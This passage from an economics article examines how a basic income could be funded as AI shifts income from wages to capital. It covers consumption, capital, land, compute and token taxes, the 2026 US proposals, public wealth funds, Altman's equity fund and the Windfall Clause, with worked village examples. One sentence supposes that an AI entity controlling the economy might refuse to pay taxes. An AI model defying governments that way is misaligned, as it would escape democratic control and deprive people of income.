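Nobody has cut the payment, and workers are better off, but the owner now has 26 times as much as a worker.

Something similar happened to Britain's basic state pension, a flat payment to retired people. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a Conservative government ended the pension's link to earnings in 1980. The pension has kept up with prices every year since 1975, but it fell from 23.2 per cent of average full-time earnings in November 1979 to 17.5 per cent by the mid-1990s, according to an official table in Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament.

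Since 2012 the British government has raised the state pension under a "triple lock", by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Curtice and Clegg (2026) report in *What a ratchet!* that the new state pension, for people who retired from 2016, has reached 35 per cent of average earnings. They object that the rule raises the pension more when price and wage growth fluctuate. If prices rise by 8 per cent and wages by 2 per cent in one year, and the reverse happens the next, wages rise by 10 per cent over the two years and the pension by 17 per cent. They would tie the pension to earnings instead, with temporary protection when prices rise faster.

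Linking the payment to earnings would work badly in an automated economy. In the village, wages halved while output tripled, so a payment linked to wages would have halved too. The economist Debraj Ray proposes a "universal basic share", a fixed fraction of GDP divided equally among the population. In *The Universal Basic Share*, Ray (2016) argues that even a payment that keeps up with inflation is a fixed commitment, and that the rest of a growing output would go to a small group of owners. He also advises governments to start with a share, because switching from a fixed sum later would look risky. He and the Norwegian economist Kalle Moene have recommended the scheme for both rich and poor countries, according to the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon.

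Growiec and colleagues argue that a payment funded by a capital tax needs to grow with capital income to keep inequality down in the long run. In the village, a payment of 1.2 a person before automation is both 12 per cent of output and 30 per cent of capital income. After automation, a payment set at 12 per cent of output is 3.6 a person, while one set at 30 per cent of capital income is 8.1. If capital's share of income then stops rising, the payment grows at the same rate under both rules.

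A payment fixed as a share of output also falls when the economy shrinks. Ray counts this as an advantage because it protects the government's budget, but it moves the risk to people who may have no wages. The Institute for Fiscal Studies has designed a compromise for the British pension, under which it would follow earnings in the long run but never rise by less than prices. After a slump, the pension would rise only with prices until earnings caught up. A universal payment could follow output in the same way, but the government would have to pay a larger share of output in bad years. If the village's output fell by 10 per cent, keeping the payment at 16.7 would take 62 per cent of output instead of 56.

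### Why income can be more equal than wealth

The tax and payment change who receives income but not who owns the machines. One person in the village owns everything at every tax rate, so the Gini coefficient for wealth stays at 0.9, the highest possible among ten people, even at 85 per cent, when the coefficient for income is 0.12. If the village repealed the tax, the coefficient for income would immediately return to 0.81.

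Ownership can also stay concentrated as the economy grows. If the workers spend all of their 18 and the owner saves half of 138, the owner buys every new machine. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, a flat consumption tax paid back equally would slow the concentration of ownership, but capital would still end up completely concentrated. To prevent that, the tax would have to take a larger proportion of larger fortunes. They want this partly to spread "real power", which they think depends on who owns the means of production as well as who receives the income.

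### Does the gap matter if everyone is richer?

A defender of the 30 per cent tax could argue that the workers' food, homes and health matter more than how their income compares with the owner's. The workers have 11.1 instead of 6, which could be the difference between poverty and comfort. Jasso notes that everyone's absolute income can rise at once, while any change in relative incomes must produce losers. A policy judged by relative income can therefore never benefit everybody.

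A related argument is that money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. *Are our inequality indicators biased*, an article from the French economic research institute OFCE, uses this to suggest that a richer society is in practice more equal than a poorer one with the same Gini coefficient. It cites research on risk which found that people would give up more than 10 per cent of a high income to avoid losing 10 per cent of a low one.

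How far this argument goes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as income rises. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the gap in well-being depends on the ratio of incomes, and the village needs a 56 per cent tax to restore the original gap. If the benefit shrinks faster, so that doubling an income from 6 to 12 adds twice as much as doubling it from 12 to 24, a tax of about 14 per cent is enough. If the benefit doesn't shrink at all, the tax has to be 85 per cent.

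The argument is weaker for things that people can get only by outbidding others, such as land in good locations and political influence. Hickel argues in *Inequality metrics and the question of power* that the more the rich spend on power, the more expensive it becomes for everyone else. Even people who care only about what they can buy therefore have a reason to care about the gap.

Suppose everyone in the village spends a tenth of their income on political campaigns. Before automation, the nine workers spend 5.4 between them and the owner spends 4.6. After automation, with a 30 per cent tax, the workers spend 10 and the owner spends 20. The workers' spending has almost doubled, but the owner now outspends them two to one. They would outspend the owner again only if the tax rate were above 51 per cent.

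## Which taxes could pay for it once wages shrink?

Work provides about three quarters of American federal tax revenue, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes on wages bring in 36 per cent, and the individual income tax another 49 per cent, about four fifths of it from wages and pensions. Wages are easy to tax because employers report them and withhold the tax from workers' pay. Investors can move their money more easily than workers can move house, and Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments tax capital more lightly.

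If AI shifts income from wages to profits, tax revenue could fall while the economy grows. Nayebi assumed in his model that the state collects 14.5 per cent of capital's income, but the companies closest to AI pay much less. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 per cent for Alphabet, 3.6 per cent for Meta, 2.4 per cent for Microsoft and 1.4 per cent for Amazon, against an official rate of 21 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profits, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Some of this tax is only delayed, because companies can deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it and will have less to deduct later.

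Bill Gates argues that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low and uniform taxes, disagrees, because companies have always been able to deduct wages in full but often had to spread the deductions for a machine over several years. That is true of the tax on company profits, but wages are also subject to payroll and income taxes, and a machine's earnings aren't. A company that borrows to buy a machine can also deduct the interest, so the tax system can end up subsidising the purchase.

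### The most that wage taxes can raise

A tax on wages raises nothing at a rate of zero, and nothing at 100 per cent if nobody then works. The Laffer curve shows how revenue changes with the tax rate. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the rate at which revenue peaks in an economy where capital receives a share α of income and workers receive 1 − α.

They assume that the stock of machines stays the same and that people work less when a tax cuts their take-home pay. At a tax rate τ, hours worked fall to (1 − τ)^ε of their untaxed level, where ε is the elasticity of labour supply. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 19 per cent tax reduces hours by 10 per cent. Output falls by less than hours do, because labour is only one of the inputs, so it drops to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)) of its untaxed level. Revenue is the tax rate times labour's share times output, so it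 rises and falls with

τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

This is highest when τ = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the most that a wage tax can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The table gives the results for an elasticity of 0.5.

| | Capital's share 40% | Capital's share 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate that raises the most | 77% | 95% |
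| Revenue as a share of output | 46% | 9.5% |
| Hours worked, compared with no tax | 48% | 22% |
| Output, compared with no tax | 64% | 86% |

The 46 per cent is a share of output that the tax has already cut by more than a third, so no sensible government would aim for it. The 9.5 per cent matters more. American governments together collect about 25 per cent of output in taxes, so if capital received 90 per cent of income, taxes on wages couldn't pay for today's public services, let alone a universal payment. This result hardly depends on how strongly people respond to taxes. Halving the elasticity to 0.25 raises the limit only from 9.5 to 9.8 per cent, because workers would receive just 10 per cent of output.

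Adding a payment worth a quarter of output would double the revenue needed, to 50 per cent of output. By the formula, wage taxes could raise that much only if labour's share were at least 67 per cent. That share is now about 53 per cent, so wage taxes alone could not fund a universal high income even today.

These are shares of output, so the amount of money could still grow. If output rose tenfold while capital's share went from 40 to 90 per cent, 9.5 per cent of the new output would be about twice as much as 46 per cent of the old. Wage taxes could then pay for a larger basic income than they can now.

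### Taxing what people consume

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines replace most labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They recommend that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes in this stage because these don't discourage saving.

Suppose someone has 100 to spend now or invest for a year at a return of 10 per cent. With a 25 per cent tax added to prices, 100 buys goods worth 80 today and 110 buys goods worth 88 next year, so the saver still gains 10 per cent by waiting. If the state instead takes half of all investment income, the saver has only 105 next year, a gain of 5 per cent. Over twenty years, money multiplies by 6.7 at 10 per cent a year and by 2.7 at 5 per cent.

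A constant tax on consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, since both wages and wealth are worth only what they can buy. A 25 per cent consumption tax is equivalent to taking 20 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of existing wealth. As wages disappear, the consumption tax becomes a tax on existing wealth alone. In theory, the state could then set the rate extremely high and pay the revenue out equally, which would make everyone's consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment.

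This depends on people believing that the rate will stay the same. Trammell and Patel point out that if the state can't commit to a rate, rich people can put off their spending until taxes fall. A new consumption tax would also reduce the value of savings people built up from taxed wages, which would hurt many pensioners.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate the consumption tax rate that would replace all present American taxes. Those taxes amount to about 25 per cent of output, and consumption is about two thirds of income, so the rate would be 0.25 ÷ 0.667, or 37.5 per cent. Also funding a payment worth a quarter of output would double the rate to 75 per cent, and an item that costs $100 before tax would sell for $175. The highest standard rate of value-added tax in the European Union is 27 per cent, in Hungary.

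Recipients would pay the tax too. If output per person had reached $240,000, the payment would be $60,000, but with a 75 per cent tax it would buy goods worth only about $34,000 before tax. The rate would have to be 120 per cent for the payment to buy a full quarter of output. People would no longer pay income tax, but this would be little help to those with no other income.

The required consumption tax rate also depends on the share of output that is consumed. At the 18 per cent growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario, consumption is only 44 per cent of output, so raising revenue equal to half of output would take a rate of 114 per cent, even before adjusting for the tax that recipients pay.

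High rates encourage people to avoid the tax. Some would buy from sellers who don't declare their income. Others would replace taxed goods with their own unpaid time, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher, and people without jobs have plenty of time. The resulting waste rises roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate from 37.5 to 75 per cent would make it about four times as large. Korinek and Lockwood suggest reducing this waste by taxing different goods at different rates. Governments could tax digital services, which are easy to monitor, at higher rates than goods often sold on the black market.

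Consumption taxes are often said to hurt the poor, who spend nearly all their income while the rich save much of theirs. But if the revenue is paid out equally, anyone who spends less than the average receives more than they pay in tax. Governments could also tax each person's income minus savings, with higher rates for people who spend more. In Daruich and Fernández's model, a basic income funded by a consumption tax left every generation better off on average, which gives some support to funding payments this way even in an economy that still depends on wages.

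Growiec and colleagues calculate that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a tax directly on capital, because the consumption tax also falls on wages and on the payment itself.

### When people consume little of what AI produces

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, most output no longer reaches human consumers. A few owners of AI companies might have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their profits. Or AI systems might run companies by themselves and use the proceeds to build more data centres and power plants. A consumption tax would then raise little, however high the rate.

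In this model, an AI entity owns all the capital, spends some of its output on its own purposes and reinvests the rest. People receive only what the government collects in tax. The government decides how much to take each year, much as a forester decides how many trees to cut. Taking more raises consumption now but leaves less capital to grow.

In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4 per cent a year. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not only to its income. If the AI entity's capital grows from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, the state takes 4 per cent of the 1,200, or 48, which is about a quarter of the year's growth. The entity starts the next year with the remaining 1,152, so both the capital and the payments it funds grow by about 15 per cent a year.

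The best rate is higher if people value extra consumption much less as they get richer. Future generations will be very rich in this scenario, so there is less reason to save for them. Under one standard assumption of this kind, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent, and the state takes nearly two thirds of the year's growth.

Governments could build on corporate income taxes, which already apply to entities that aren't people. But companies can deduct interest and the declining value of their equipment, which roughly exempts the normal return on investment. A tax of this kind has to include that return. The model also leaves out the possibility that an AI entity controlling the whole economy would refuse to pay.

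### Would a tax on capital fall on workers?

Korinek and Lockwood show that, while people are still the main consumers, replacing a tax on capital's normal return with a consumption tax can leave everyone better off. Their proof assumes that nobody has trouble borrowing and that each person's earning ability stays the same. If tax evasion or politics limits the consumption tax, they recommend some tax on capital as well. A small one does little harm because it stops only the investments that were barely worth making and raises money from the rest. They acknowledge that economists disagree, and that Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez have recommended taxing capital income, including the normal return.

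Trammell and Patel call for a global, progressive tax on capital, which would also discourage saving. They accept that this would do more damage than it does today in an automated economy, which would grow by building more machines, but they think limiting inequality is worth it. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidise small ones. People expected to live long enough to spend about half of the money they leave behind, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less. A rule that makes rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year would have a similar effect, though Trammell and Patel describe it as a clumsy way of taxing savings at 100 per cent.

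Albrecht argues that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as they still earn wages. Suppose savers would rather spend their money than accept a return below 3 per cent after tax. If the state takes half the return, machines have to earn 6 per cent before tax. Owners stop replacing some machines until the rest are scarce enough to earn that much. With fewer machines, workers produce less and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital elsewhere, but it could not make them save.

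The table shows how large the effect could be in the long run in the village with an elasticity of substitution of 2, if savers want a 3 per cent return after tax and machines lose either 30 or 23 per cent of their value a year.

| Machines' yearly loss of value | Tax on the return | Stock of machines | Output | Wages | Labour share | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 977 | 425 | 103 | 24% | 0 |
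| 30% | 50% | 517 | 268 | 82 | 31% | 15 |
| 23% | None | 62,500 | 16,900 | 650 | 4% | 0 |
| 23% | 50% | 3,906 | 1,314 | 181 | 14% | 117 |

With the faster loss of value, the tax costs workers 21 in wages and raises only 15, so they are worse off even if they receive all the revenue. With the slower one, they lose 469 in wages and could get back at most 117, even though wages are only 4 per cent of output before the tax. In both cases the tax increases labour's share of income by making the whole village poorer.

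A small labour share alone therefore does not refute Albrecht's argument, which holds as long as an extra machine raises wages. The argument stops applying when machines and workers are perfect substitutes, because the village's wages are then 50 however many machines there are. Each machine would produce half its own value a year and lose 30 per cent of that value, leaving a return of 20 per cent. A 50 per cent tax on that return would still leave 10 per cent, so owners would keep building machines. With 977 machines, the tax would raise 98 a year without lowering wages.

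At that point, the cost falls on people who will receive the payment later. Suppose machines worth 1,000 return 20 per cent a year, and their owners reinvest 80 per cent of what they keep after tax. A 25 per cent tax pays out 50 in the first year, and the payment grows by 12 per cent a year. A 50 per cent tax pays out 100 in the first year, but the payment grows by only 8 per cent a year. The lower tax pays more after about nineteen years, and about 50 per cent more after thirty.

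In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse and then recover once the stock of machines catches up with automation. A heavy tax on capital when wages are lowest would delay the recovery, because it would slow the building of those machines.

The dispute depends partly on how much rich people would save if their returns fell. Albrecht treats the return that savers demand as fixed, but he acknowledges that this is a benchmark and may not hold. People who own far more than they could ever spend might keep investing at a lower return, and a tax would then fall mainly on them. Trammell and Patel's prediction that inequality will keep growing relies on such people saving a great deal, but it does not establish whether they would save as much if the state took half their returns.

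### Taxing rents and land

A tax on economic rent avoids the problem that Albrecht describes, because the owner would have made the investment anyway. One way to tax only rent is a cash-flow tax, under which a company deducts the full cost of an investment immediately but can't deduct interest. The robot from the first section costs $100,000 and earns $12,000 a year, when the normal return is $5,000. With a 40 per cent tax, the company saves $40,000 in tax when it buys the robot, so its own investment is $60,000. It then keeps $7,200 of the robot's yearly earnings, which is 12 per cent of its investment, the same return as without the tax.

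The state in effect pays $40,000, or 40 per cent of the robot's price, and receives 40 per cent of its earnings, or $4,800 a year. That $40,000 could have earned $2,000 a year elsewhere, so the state gains $2,800 a year, which is 40 per cent of the $7,000 of rent. A robot that earned only the normal return would still yield 5 per cent after tax, so companies would still buy it.

Companies with losses have no tax bill from which to subtract the deduction, so the state would have to send them money for the tax to work as intended. At present, this would mean large payments to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. High profits can also be a reward for risk. If nine out of ten AI companies fail, investors need the tenth to earn a great deal, and a special tax on the survivor would discourage them from funding any of the ten.

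Land is the classic source of rent, since taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it there is. Korinek and Lockwood add radio frequencies, satellite orbits, the minerals used in computer chips and data that nobody can copy. But tax officials often can't tell what part of a property's value comes from the land. A farmer who irrigates a field raises its price, and taxing that increase would discourage other farmers from improving theirs.

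The more serious limit is how much money a tax on natural resources could raise. Trammell and Patel put the income from all such resources at no more than about 5 per cent of world income, and that share has long been flat or falling. Five per cent of American output is about $4,800 a person a year, and the state could collect that much only by taking all of the rent. If output per person rose to $240,000 and the share stayed the same, the limit would be $12,000 a year, which is a basic income but far from a high one.

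Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world and land comes to limit further growth, though they think this may be a long way off. Until then, taxes on land and other natural resources could fund part of a payment, but not most of it.

### Robots, computing power and tokens

Many proposals would tax AI itself. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, traces the idea to Bill Gates, who proposed a robot tax in 2017. A compute tax would apply to the chips or computing power that AI uses. A token tax would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and that companies use to price their services.

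| | What the state taxes | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or operating a robot | Build machines that fall outside the legal definition, or use software |
| Compute tax | Chips or computing power | Design AI that needs less computing, or build data centres elsewhere |
| Token tax | The sale of AI output | Change what counts as a token, or run a model on their own machines |

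Robots and chips are capital, so taxing them discourages companies from buying them. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want to leave them untaxed until AI systems absorb most output. Before then, they would tax tokens and robot services, but only when consumers buy them. If businesses paid the tax too, the price of a sandwich would include the tax on the bakery's AI accountant and the tax on the AI that orders the café's bread, and goods that pass through many companies would bear the most tax. This advice suits AI companies, and Korinek discloses an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but it also follows from a standard result in tax theory that is more than fifty years old.

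Albrecht makes the same point with an analogy in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. If some people have ladders for picking coconuts and others climb with their bare hands, taxing ladders doesn't help the climbers. Making ladders cheap and taxing the coconuts is better.

The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* explains that some supporters of compute taxes want to slow AI down and others want to raise money. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called the tax a sensible way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026). But the more a tax reduces the use of AI, the less money it raises, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out. Companies also need less computing over time to train a given model, which shrinks what the state can tax.

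Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz offer a better argument for slowing some kinds of automation. They show that when redistribution is costly, a tax on machines that replace workers can be worthwhile because it encourages companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. This helps wages only while people still have valuable skills for those tools to enhance, and it stops helping once machines can do nearly everything.

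Growiec and colleagues find that in the short run, a token tax could reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital, because AI companies have so few owners. They expect the effect to fade as AI software's share of national income falls towards zero. A 10 per cent tax would raise 1 per cent of national income if AI software earned 10 per cent of it, but only 0.1 per cent if that share fell to 1 per cent. Companies could also avoid the tax by cutting the price of AI and taking their profits on something else, since software prices are easier to manipulate than the rent on a machine.

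Their framework separates software from the hardware that runs it, but in practice the price of a token includes the cost of chips and electricity. Chips are part of the physical capital whose share Growiec and colleagues expect to grow. A tax on the full price of tokens might therefore keep raising money, but mostly as a tax on hardware. It would miss any company that ran AI in its own robot factories and sold only the products.

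They also discuss two alternatives that companies would find harder to avoid. One is a tax on electricity, which power companies already measure, though AI developers could escape some of it by making their systems more efficient. The other, proposed by Larsen and colleagues, is to limit the number of robots and chips, auction permits that companies must buy before building them, and share out the proceeds as a citizens' dividend.

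### The proposals of 2026

American politicians proposed several AI taxes in 2026. The table lists four, drawing on Osmonbekov and on Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

| Sponsors | What they would tax | Rate | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs | Tokens or AI revenue, whichever raises more | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, rising when unemployment is above 5% | Jobs in care, housing, infrastructure and other fields |
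| Representative Andrea Salinas | Electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, affordable housing, clean-up of waste sites, infrastructure |
| Senator Ron Wyden | The total receipts of data-centre operators | Not yet set | Mainly people harmed by AI's effects on the economy |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, with payment in shares | 50% | Payments to Americans, or other uses that Congress chooses |

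In September, Senator Mark Kelly also proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", which would use taxes on technology companies to help workers, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay a 10 per cent token tax.

In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Rep. Greg Casar says his bill has two measures because companies might otherwise change the definition of a token to reduce their tax. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can define a token, since companies can divide and rearrange digital data however they like. Measuring revenue avoids that difficulty, but it doesn't help with open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves without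 buying anything. Casar's office says a company that runs such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to prove why a company was using AI, which is much harder than checking its sales.

None of these taxes on AI's sales or electricity would raise enough for a universal payment. Paying every American $10,000 a year would cost $3.4 trillion annually. A 3 per cent tax would raise that only if AI companies had revenue of about $113 trillion, more than three times the output of the American economy. If their revenue reached a tenth of American output, the tax would raise about $290 a person. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 a person. The rates in Casar's bill would rise with unemployment, but he designed it to create jobs, which is a more realistic aim for a programme of that size.

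Several of the experts Leddy quotes would rather change the general tax system than tax AI separately. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings argue that AI's gains will mostly go to capital, so Congress should change how it taxes all capital. The Tax Foundation recommends taxing the profits from AI. It opposes the proposal by Wyden and Senator Mark Warner to end the immediate deduction for data centres, because investors might build them in other countries instead. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute would start by abolishing data centre subsidies, since he expects companies to build the centres anyway.

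The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that favours progressive taxes, wants to tax gains in the value of shares each year or when heirs inherit them. An investor whose shares rise from $1 million to $100 million now owes no tax on the gain until a sale, and if the investor dies first, the heirs may never owe any. A consumption tax would apply to this fortune only when someone spent it, while a yearly tax on gains would apply even if the owner kept reinvesting.

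## What changes if people own the machines instead of being paid out of taxes?

A government could change who owns the machines instead of taxing their owners. Under universal basic capital, every person would have a stake in productive capital and receive income from it. With a public wealth fund, the state would hold the shares on everyone's behalf.

Replacing the tax with shared ownership doesn't in itself change anyone's income. In the ten-person village after automation, a 56 per cent tax left each worker with 18 and the owner with 138. If a village fund owned 56 per cent of the machines instead, it would collect 150 a year and pay everyone 15. With a wage of 3, each worker would again have 18. The owner would again have 138, made up of 120 from the remaining machines plus the same payment and wage. Growiec and colleagues also find in their model that a capital tax shared out equally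 spreads income exactly as equal stakes would. The case for ownership therefore has to rest on other grounds.

### Does a stake grow by itself?

Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in a stake because it keeps up with the capital stock automatically, while a cash payment needs an indexation rule. A stake in a fixed fraction of all capital does keep up, but the village fund's fraction shrinks if the fund pays out everything it earns and the old owner buys every new machine.

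Suppose the village's machines are worth 2,700 and return 10 per cent a year, wages stay at 3, the workers spend all their income and the owner saves half.

| | Payment at the start | Payment after 20 years | Machines after 20 years | Owner's income after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pays out all its returns | 15 | 15 | 4,980 | 366 |
| Fund reinvests enough to keep 56% of the machines | 7 | 20 | 7,680 | 364 |
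| 56% tax on capital income | 15 | 25 | 4,460 | 226 |

In the first row, the fund ends up with 30 per cent of the machines, and the payment falls behind just as one tied to prices does. In the second, people receive less than half the payment at first, but more than the original amount after about fifteen years. A fund with shares in companies that reinvest their profits is in a similar position, though it would still have no stake in companies that others start later.

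The tax pays more because it also covers new machines. The drawback is that an owner who builds a machine keeps only 44 per cent of what it earns, compared with all of it under the fund. The table is based on the owner saving half of any income, whatever the return. If the tax made the owner save less, the payment it funds would grow more slowly. Public ownership avoids discouraging investment only if it takes no share of new private capital, and a fund that takes none has to save to keep its share of the total.

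### Insurance and legal claims

Korinek and Lockwood value public stakes partly as insurance, because nobody knows how far AI will go. If it stalls, the shares return little, but people still earn wages that the government can tax. If it replaces most workers, revenue from taxing wages collapses while the shares gain value. A tax on profits would also raise more in that case, but American taxes on capital are low, and Congress would have to raise them during the upheaval.

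Korinek and Lockwood also see public stakes as a way to rely less on taxes that discourage investment. In theory, the least harmful tax on capital is an unexpected one-time tax, because it can't discourage investments that people have already made. They consider such a tax impractical because investors would fear a repeat. They suggest that public stakes can achieve much the same without that fear, though this depends on how the state acquires them.

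Unlike a tax on income, stakes narrow the wealth gap. If each villager personally held an equal part of the 56 per cent, the Gini coefficient for wealth would fall from 0.9 to 0.4. A public wealth fund falls between individual stakes and a tax, because the villagers own the machines together but none of them has a share to sell or vote.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the proposals by how much control they give people over capital. With a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund also gives the state shareholder votes and dividends, wherever a company moves. With universal basic capital, citizens hold the votes and receive the dividends directly, so their payments no longer depend on a yearly budget. Trammell and Ho extend the ranking to a version in which each citizen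 could switch off a particular piece of equipment, much as workers can strike, but they acknowledge that this would carry immense risks if governments did it badly.

Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy shares with their cash payments. They find three possible reasons. People may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated capital may give its owners power over everyone else, so spreading it would protect even those who would rather spend the money. A large fund can also buy into private companies that small savers can't reach. This last reason matters more if Trammell and Patel are right that the best returns increasingly come from such companies.

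### Buying shares and taking them

A public fund that buys shares at the market price transfers very little wealth, because the sellers receive full value. If the state borrows $1 trillion at 4 per cent and the shares return 7 per cent on average, it gains $30 billion a year, or about $90 per American, as a reward for bearing risk. The fund makes a larger profit only if the market has underestimated AI.

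Such a purchase can still work as insurance. If AI companies' value rose tenfold, the fund would hold $10 trillion, and spending 5 per cent of it a year would give each person about $1,460, before subtracting interest on the debt. If their value halved, 5 per cent would be $25 billion, which wouldn't cover the $40 billion of interest.

The German economist Giacomo Corneo proposed a fund of this broad type in 2018 that would pay its returns to everyone as a social dividend. Growiec and colleagues describe such schemes as funds that invest money supplied by governments or companies. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), Corneo showed that a fund can share out capital's returns without the waste that very high income tax rates cause. But if the initial money comes from taxes, those taxes do the redistributing, and the fund determines when people receive the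 benefit.

A levy in shares, by contrast, takes wealth from existing shareholders. Suppose a company worth 100 has 100 shares and must give the state another 100 new shares for nothing. The company still owns the same machines, so each share is now worth half as much. The old shareholders have lost 50 and the state has gained 50, just as if it had taxed away half the value of their shares. An article supporting Senator Sanders's plan, from the LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, describes it as a tax that AI firms pay in stock. *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2026), makes a similar proposal for the most important AI firms.

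Collecting shares from companies has practical advantages over collecting cash. OpenAI has no profits to tax but is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it can issue shares without selling any data centres. Officials also don't need to value a company to take a fixed fraction of its shares.

### Earlier designs

In 1994 the American economist John Roemer designed a market economy in which everyone would own the large firms equally. Each adult would receive the same number of coupons, which they could exchange only for shares in mutual funds that owned the firms. Nobody could buy coupons with money, so the rich couldn't buy out the poor. A person's coupons would return to the state at death. The shares would come from firms that the state already owned or had taken over.

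Mark Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, proposed in 2025 that large firms transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everybody. He would base each firm's contribution on its domestic sales, Growiec and colleagues report, so that moving abroad would not reduce what it owed.

Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) set out the most detailed early plan from the AI industry. Each year, companies above a certain size would give an American Equity Fund newly issued shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value, and owners of private land would pay the fund 2.5 per cent of the land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18.

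Altman estimated that American companies were worth $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years. He then subtracted 15 per cent for the effect of the tax on prices, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5 per cent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. Roughly five eighths of the payment would come in shares.

The 15 per cent fall in prices looks too small. Suppose shares that cost 100 pay investors 4 a year, an amount that grows with the company. The levy would shrink the investors' share of the company by 2.5 per cent a year, so they would need about 6.5 a year for every 100 they invest to do as well as before. Shares that pay 4 would then sell for only 62. If land prices fell as much, the payment would be just under $10,000. For prices to fall by only 15 per cent, companies would have to pay out about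 14 per cent of their value each year, or investors would have to accept lower returns.

Altman's fund is closer to a yearly wealth tax than to a permanent store of public capital, because it distributes the shares as it receives them. A founder who never sold a share would own half of the original stake after about 27 years. Altman proposed phasing the levy in, with the full rate applying only once GDP had risen by 50 per cent. He also proposed a constitutional amendment to stop voters from raising it too far. He admitted that companies would have a reason to return money to shareholders instead of investing it in growth.

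*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The arrangement involves no shares. The promise costs a company little while such profits seem unlikely, so it is easier to obtain now than later. Korinek and Lockwood group windfall clauses with universal basic capital among the private ways of spreading AI's gains.

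Companies that promise to share future profits can back out as those profits come closer. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit took an ordinary shareholding instead. A profit-sharing clause is more reliable if a court can enforce it and outsiders have the right to sue.

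### The proposals of 2026

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, whose text he released in June, would reach well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with other lines of business would first have to split off its AI business, as the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*.

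Sanders puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. The bill authorises payments of 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, or $350 billion, about $1,020 for every resident. Congress would still have to approve the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. Americans would therefore have no legal claim to a dividend, which removes one of the main reasons to prefer ownership to a tax.

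Raising cash for the payments is another difficulty. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares, yet large American companies typically pay dividends of only 1 or 2 per cent of their share price, and several AI companies pay none. To raise more cash, the fund would have to sell shares voluntarily, press companies to pay higher dividends, or borrow. The LPE Project's article suggests regularly selling shares and borrowing against the fund's holdings.

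The levy would also apply to any shares a company issues later. If a company sold new shares for $100 million to build a data centre, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Its existing private shareholders would break even only if the data centre was worth $200 million. The company could avoid this by borrowing or by using its own profits, but young companies without profits rely on new investors. The rule would keep the fund's stake at 50 per cent, but it would discourage new investment, which a one-off levy would not.

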